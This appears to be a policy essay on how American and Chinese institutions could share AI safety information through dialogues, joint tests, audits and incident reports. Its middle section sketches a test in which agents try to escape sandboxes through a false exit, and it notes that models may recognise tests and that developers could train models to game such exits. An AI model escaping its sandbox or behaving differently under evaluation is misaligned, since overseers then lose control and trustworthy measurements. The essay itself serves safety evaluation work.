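The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists for unofficial talks. In Venice in 2024, the participants proposed joint research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on governments to require developers to test advanced models before deployment and report the results to the authorities. The participants exchange judgments and recommendations, so there is little confidential information to leak, but most of them have no control over company records.

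The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version in May 2024. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports give American and Chinese officials a common account of AI's risks, but they rely mainly on published evidence, so they can't include results that a developer has withheld.

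Researchers from both countries also contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 joint paper on research priorities. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. These categories help scientists find common projects, but the paper contains no test results from companies.

Peer review has changed what a Chinese developer published. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and the journal said in an editorial that the authors had added details of their safety evaluation in response to the referees. Referees can ask specific questions, and an author who wants the paper published has a reason to answer. But the paper came out eight months after R1, too late to warn the people who had already downloaded the weights.

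### Shared tests

In a shared test, an institute that both sides trust would run the same test on American and Chinese models and return only limited results. It might report whether a model scored above or below an agreed limit without releasing the transcripts. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly allowed foreign military observation flights over their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

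Western and allied governments have already tried joint testing. In November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in a pilot exercise. They used testing software from Britain and Singapore. Singapore's program, Project Moonshot, is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The following month, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

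China was not a founding member of the network and doesn't seem to have joined since. Two national institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, but both were Western. Chinese and American institutes don't appear to have publicly tested a model together.

Singapore would be a sensible host for a shared test, since it belongs to the network and has its own testing software. Its testers could download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computers, so DeepSeek would never see the questions. To test Claude, they would have to either send the questions to Anthropic's servers or persuade Anthropic to hand over the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test questions private. Until such environments are reliable, the test would be easier to run on the Chinese models than on most of the leading American ones,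 and Beijing might object to that.

### Export controls and secrecy laws

American export controls cover some technical information as well as chips. Giving controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China. But the controls generally don't apply to information that its owner has published, so an American tester may be freer to publish a method than to send it privately to a Chinese laboratory. Private exchange is especially difficult with Z.ai, the Chinese developer most willing to answer foreign questions, because the Commerce Department put it on its Entity List of restricted companies in January 2025.

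The rules can also change with little warning. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at the end of June, but reserved the right to reconsider. A Chinese institute that had arranged to test either model could have lost access suddenly. Anthropic also bars Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, so government permission alone might not be enough.

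Chinese law creates other risks. The state secrets law and the data security law both use broad terms, and a company may not know in advance how an official will interpret them. The data security law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. Exporting "important data" requires a security assessment, but under rules issued in March 2024 a company needn't treat data as important unless the authorities have said that it is. Under those rules, a company could probably export a model's refusal rate, but probably not a record of how an agent broke into a Chinese power company.

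Because of China's vulnerability rules, an exchange would also have to leave out any unpublished software flaw that an agent discovered during a test.

### Exchanging a test without its questions

Loss of control is a promising subject for a first exchange. At a discussion in Washington in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on loss-of-control tests and on models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how developers could build sandboxes that really constrain their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information and adding to it later.

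In a hypothetical exchange, the US Commerce Department's testing centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to measure how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox when it gets stuck. They agree on a short description of the method:

- Each task has two versions, one that the agent can solve inside the sandbox and one that it can't.
- The sandbox has a false exit, which looks like a route to the internet but only records attempts to use it.
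- Testers run each version 200 times and count the runs in which the agent tries to leave.
- They also count the runs in which the agent writes that it may be in a test.

Each side writes its own tasks and keeps them secret. Neither shares its prompts, sandbox software or elicitation techniques, or says anything about unreleased models.

They first need to find out whether their tests measure the same thing. Both therefore run them on a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Suppose they get these results:

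| Tester | Attempts to leave when the task is impossible | Attempts to leave when the task is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | 30 of 200 (15%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 of 200 (16%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

The difference between 15% and 16% could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. The difference between 1% and 14% is much too large to be chance. Both institutes tested the same model, so the cause must be their tasks or their scoring. Perhaps the Shanghai testers counted an agent's routine attempt to download a software package as an attempt to escape. They could check their records, tighten the rule and run the test again without showing the Americans any of their tasks.

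Once the results agree, each institute can use the method on models from its own country. Both would benefit from having a better test, even if they kept the models' scores private. They could also exchange broad ranges, such as "below 1%" or "above 10%", but a finer ranking would be unreliable because the institutes would use different tasks.

Sharing the method would leak little, because it measures a tendency and doesn't explain how to make an agent more capable. A careless developer could train its model to avoid false exits and then claim that the model was safe, so the testers would need to keep changing how the exits look. If the testers published a description of the method, American export controls would be unlikely to apply to it.

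Alibaba may be able to contribute, since its researchers made a similar comparison of sandbox escapes in September. The company doesn't answer the AI Safety Index survey, but its engineers might be willing to discuss how they scored escape attempts.

### Auditors inside the companies

Some information is too sensitive to publish, but a company could still let an independent auditor see it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors inspect models, training records and security, and interview staff. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

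They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. A government that distrusts a foreign developer, as the American government might distrust DeepSeek or the Chinese government might distrust OpenAI, would probably want the highest level.

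American companies are only beginning to accept such scrutiny. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees' access. Companies' written plans for internal audit are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers and gave seven of them zero for the involvement of internal auditors. It scored only the documents, so some companies may do more than they have written down.

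Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would accredit auditors and write rules for reporting incidents. The founders expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments, and they haven't decided who can join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Alibaba is unlikely to join soon, given that the body can't yet count on Meta.

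A Chinese developer would have trouble letting in an American auditor, because allowing staff interviews or sharing training records could violate China's secrecy laws. It could more easily hire a Chinese auditor who follows a shared international standard, but foreigners would then need some way to check the auditor.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. For years, China refused to let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese companies' auditors. In 2020 Congress passed a law that put those companies, including Alibaba, at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviewed audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. Brundage and colleagues suggest this board as a model for supervising AI auditors.

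The agreement shows that Beijing can permit outside checks when Chinese companies have enough to lose. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would permit them for AI, because a company's accounts are less closely connected to national security than the records of its most advanced model.

### A report in two parts

Developers in different countries could also report incidents on the same form, with one part for the public and another for governments. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which details. They point out that existing public databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that never become public.

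Stelling and colleagues note that companies following the European code of practice give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs. An incident form could combine the two approaches, with one part sent to a regulator and another published.

| Subject | Public part | Government-only part |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the incident began, and when the developer found it | A full timeline |
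| Model | Whether it was public or internal | Its name and version, and the safeguards in use |
| What happened | A short description | Logs, internet addresses and stolen passwords |
| Victims | Their number and type | Their names and contacts |
| Cause | The type of mistake | The exact flaw, until the maker has fixed it |
| Response | What the developer has changed | Evidence that the change works |

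With such a form, readers would have known how long OpenAI took to report the Medicare access after discovering it.

The form would suit incident reports better than early, informal exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says information sharing can happen informally and before any harm, for instance when a developer briefs officials on preliminary test findings. The Forum explains elsewhere that incident reporting happens afterwards, usually within a fixed time, and that the information normally goes only from the company to an authority. A developer that had to complete the whole form before mentioning a suspicion might wait too long.

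American lawmakers and officials are working on several reporting systems. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in July the White House created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software flaws that AI discovers, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill with a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory and add reviews by independent organisations. If these systems use different reporting forms, it will be harder to agree on a common one with China.

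China could adopt the public part without changing what its companies tell officials, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

### Which route could change a silent developer

| Route | What passes | Who checks it | What could leak | Main legal obstacle | Tried between Americans and Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | The members | Details of defences and of unreleased models | Antitrust law, Chinese vulnerability rules | Apparently not |
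| Scientific exchange | Published evidence, recommendations | Co-authors and referees | Little | Few for published work | Yes, often |
| Shared tests | Methods and limited scores | A neutral institute | Test questions, closed models | Export controls | Apparently not |
| Auditors | Private records to the auditor, a summary to others | The auditor | Trade secrets, security details | Chinese secrecy and data laws | For company accounts, but apparently not for AI |
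| Common report | Facts about an incident | The authority that receives it | Unfixed flaws, victims' names | Chinese vulnerability rules | Apparently not |

Four developers didn't answer the July 2026 survey, and they would probably respond to different approaches. Scientific exchange has worked best with DeepSeek, as referees have already obtained safety information from the company. DeepSeek also writes frankly for other engineers about its agents' misbehaviour. A journal or conference that asked for safety results with every paper on a new model might get more information from DeepSeek than another questionnaire would, but only while DeepSeek wanted to publish there.

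Alibaba has more to lose commercially. It sells to foreign customers, and its shares remained listed in New York after the American and Chinese governments settled their dispute over financial audits. Few buyers seem to be asking for an independent safety audit yet, but if large customers or stock exchanges asked for one, Alibaba would have a reason to find an auditor Beijing would accept.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum doesn't make a company answer the survey. All four members in the survey eventually answered, compared with only one of the five developers outside the Forum. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already members when they failed to answer in July 2025, and so was Meta, which didn't answer until 2026. The Forum could still give DeepSeek or Alibaba early warning of jailbreaks that work on their own models, which the survey can't.

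xAI and Mistral face none of the Chinese legal obstacles, and they could join most of these exchanges tomorrow. New York's reporting law will apply to xAI from January, and European law already applies to Mistral if its models are powerful enough. For these two, a compulsory incident report is more likely to produce information than an invitation to another voluntary scheme.
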